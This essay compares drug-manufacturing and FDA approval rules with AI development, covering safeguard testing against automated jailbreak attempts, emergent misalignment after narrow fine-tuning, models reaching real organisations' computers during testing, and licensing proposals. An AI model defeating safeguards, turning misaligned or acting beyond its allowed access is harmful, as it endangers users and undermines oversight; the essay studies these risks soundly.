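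Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot that answers questions on anything. Suppose a developer tries, and divides the questions into 50 subjects in each of 20 languages, or 1,000 subgroups. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one subgroup is below 1%, the developer needs 299 questions with no failures, as with the filter for test questions. All 1,000 subgroups need 299,000 questions, which is feasible if software can mark the answers. But these tests wouldn't measure the failure rate on any subject the developer hadn't thought of.

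Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by validating particular uses of a model, besides validating their tools. A company that uses a language model only to sort deviation reports can describe the reports, test the model on each site's data and forbid its use elsewhere. The client described in Pharmaceutical Online now restricts its classifier similarly.

This works better for the developer's customers than for the developer, which may sell the same model to a hospital, a school and a bank. Some of the worst risks come from uses that nobody intended. For those, the developer can specify what the model must not do, such as give useful help with making a nerve agent. Drug specifications similarly limit impurities, and a chemist testing for known impurities may notice an unknown one as an extra peak on the chromatogram. But developers have no instrument that displays every behaviour of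 a model, so their list of prohibitions will always be less complete than it looks.

### Answers that vary

People who inspect vials by eye aren't deterministic either. An inspector might reject a vial in the morning and pass the same one in the afternoon. The draft accepts this. If a firm tests a model less thoroughly because an operator checks its output, the firm has to monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". A model must also match the process it replaces, so a firm that replaces its inspectors has to know how often they are wrong.

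Firms can judge a language model in the same way, by giving it a set of known defects, measuring how many it misses, and deciding whether that rate is tolerable. This method doesn't require the model to give identical answers to the same input. Identical answers aren't much protection anyway, since a deterministic camera that misses a certain kind of crack will miss it every time.

Variation can even help. Suppose a model misses a crack 10% of the time, at random. If the firm runs it three times on each vial and goes with the majority, it will miss a crack only when at least two runs do:

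3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The miss rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the model misses the same difficult vials on every run, though, repetition achieves nothing.

The comparison with visual inspection is weaker for a public chatbot because some users try to make it fail, while a cracked vial doesn't try to get past the inspector. Suppose a safeguard fails at random once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. But a user who automates 10,000 attempts has a

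1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

chance of getting through at least once, and a skilled attacker will do better than random guessing. Developers should therefore measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard as well as how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Good chemistry answers, bad behaviour

Not knowing what makes output vary is a bigger problem than the variation itself. A drug maker can experiment with mixing time, moisture and temperature until it knows which combinations produce good tablets. Regulators call an approved range of such settings a "design space", and a firm can change settings within it without seeking approval each time. Cuddy told O'Connell that flexible arrangements like this usually depend on a better understanding of the product and process.

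AI developers have no comparable understanding of how training data affects behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

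*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A careful reviewer might have rejected the insecure code or the bad financial advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that would be much harder to reject. The researchers trained one set of models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and another set on the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too, possibly because further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains.

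Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would get worse answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question, then looked for a relationship between that activity and the harmlessness of its later answers. On sets of 320 harmful questions and 1,414 everyday ones, the predictions were better than chance but explained only 20% to 50% of the variation. They also needed scores from models they had already fine-tuned to work out the relationship, so a developer couldn't use this method to approve a new dataset before training on it.

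Varying the learning rate during training didn't help either. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow dataset, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. These results may overstate the danger in an ordinary training run, because the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and the low-compute LoRA training method, and a frontier developer would normally mix such data with much other material. But they still show that a person can't reliably judge a dataset's effects by reading it.

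Good records are part of the remedy, because drug makers learned which settings matter partly by comparing many batches. A developer that logs its exact data and tests the model after each stage can look for patterns in what went wrong. This takes time, and frontier developers do far fewer large training runs than a factory makes batches, so they will have to learn mostly from small models. Until their predictions improve, they can use training records to investigate bad behaviour but not to rule it out in advance. They also can't yet justify a design space for training data, so they need to test the model again after each significant change to the data.

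### Cost and paperwork

Repeated testing and record-keeping cost money and delay releases. The FDA stopped enforcing parts of its electronic records rule in 2003, partly because of complaints about the cost and delay, and regulators still worry about both. According to EMA, officials at the February meeting wanted to avoid an administrative burden that would hinder responsible innovation. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a November conference made a similar case for simplifying Europe's rules on AI in healthcare products.

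Regulators are also slow to update their rules. GMP Publishing reports that the planned completion date for the revised European annex on validation has moved from December 2026 to April 2028. A detailed rule for AI training that took this long to write might describe methods developers had already abandoned.

Some paperwork is useless because the firm has already decided the outcome. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that Kevin O'Donnell, a senior Irish inspector, warned at a conference in April about risk assessments that staff perform to reach a predetermined conclusion. The regulators and industry audience generally agreed that regulation couldn't fix a bad company culture and that trying would be counterproductive. An AI developer could easily produce this kind of assessment if it announced a release date before assessing the risks.

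The best answer to the complaint about cost is to match the controls to the risk. O'Donnell described how uncertainty, importance and complexity should determine the formality of an assessment. A new reward signal for a frontier model would rate highly on all three, while correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions usually wouldn't.

But somebody has to rate the risk before knowing the result, and a reviewer would probably have put the popular chemistry answers in the lowest category. Scaling controls to risk therefore suits reviews and approvals, which take people's time, better than basic logging, which software can do with few resources. A developer that logs everything and reviews only the changes that look risky will still have the evidence when a change that looked harmless goes wrong.

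### When research becomes production

Drug companies do most of their early research outside the GxP rules. Chemists can make and discard thousands of compounds before good laboratory practice applies, which is generally when the safety studies that precede human trials begin. Good manufacturing practice applies when the company makes the drug for people to take. Companies can leave their preparations too late, and the British regulator has set up a service, AdvanceGxP, to help them consider the rules earlier (RAPS, *UK MHRA launches service to support early consideration of good practices*).

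AI companies have no such natural boundary. The same engineers may use the same code and computers for experiments and products, and a successful experiment can become the released model. If the record rules started at release, the developer might already have lost the history of the earlier stages, but requiring formal approval for every small experiment would slow research greatly.

Drug discovery is also a poor precedent because a compound still in the lab rarely hurts anyone outside it, whereas an AI model can do outside harm during development. Claude models got into real organisations' computers while Anthropic was still testing what they could do. Someone can also steal a model before its release, and a company can use it internally without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, treats unapproved internal use as one of the main difficulties.

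The proposal would apply the rules before training to any model that will use more than a certain amount of computing. A regulator can check this in advance, although the proposal acknowledges that such a threshold may be a poor way to exclude safe models. Conversely, the threshold could miss fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour with very little computing. The rule could address this by also counting the computing used to train the original model.

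Another possibility is to let researchers train what they like with automatic logging, but forbid them to use a checkpoint in a released model unless the checkpoint's record is complete. The same condition would apply to any model that generates training data for the released one. Drug factories similarly hold back ingredients until they are approved for use. Researchers would have a strong reason to keep the logs running, because they would have to retrain even a very good model if its record had a gap. This rule wouldn't prevent harm from a model that never leaves the company, so experiments with dangerous abilities would also need security controls from the start.

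### Should AI have its own FDA?

A perfect record of how a drug was made doesn't make its formula safe. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The product contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. A modern batch record would have listed the diethylene glycol and included the signature of the person who weighed it.

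Better records would have helped the FDA find the 633 crates that the company had shipped, but to keep the next poison off the market, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked. It also made good manufacturing practice a legal requirement.

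Drug regulators began checking the safety of the formula 24 years before the law required every batch to follow good manufacturing practice. AI law is developing in the opposite order. The laws in the EU, California and New York require documents and reports, but none requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. An auditor can compare a training record with the developer's own plan, but no regulator has decided that the plan is safe.

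*Certified Safe* argues for filling this gap with approval regulation, based mainly on how American authorities certify aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to start training, and would have to forecast how the model's abilities would grow. While the model trained under supervision, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The model could go on sale only after it passed, and only under stated conditions.

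The proposal argues that few companies can afford to train such models, that these companies all go through much the same stages, and that they know far more about the risks than the government does. It names OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and RAND's Jason Matheny among those who had publicly supported approval regulation. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop had already drawn on the FDA's methods in a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

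In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, the risks can spread from one system to another, and many companies share responsibility for the result.

The first two of these problems are the most serious. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Drug trials measure harms that occur at a steady rate by giving the drug to many patients, but nobody can release a model thousands of times to see how often it causes a catastrophe.

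Both sides see value in better testing. *Certified Safe* accepts that nobody yet has a full list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to test them, and puts better evaluation among its most urgent recommendations. Carpenter and Ezell also saw better testing as a way to overcome some of the problems. The two sides disagree mainly over whether to create the approval system before the tests are good. A regulator that created one now might have to reject almost everything or approve models on weak evidence.

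The FDA's history gives some support for starting early. The 1938 law was weak, but it required thalidomide's maker to apply to the agency before selling the drug in the United States, and it let the agency refuse. An AI regulator could likewise start with the power to delay a release when a developer's evidence is plainly inadequate. It would still need trustworthy test records, because a developer that submitted the best of 27 versions could pass a weak test by luck.
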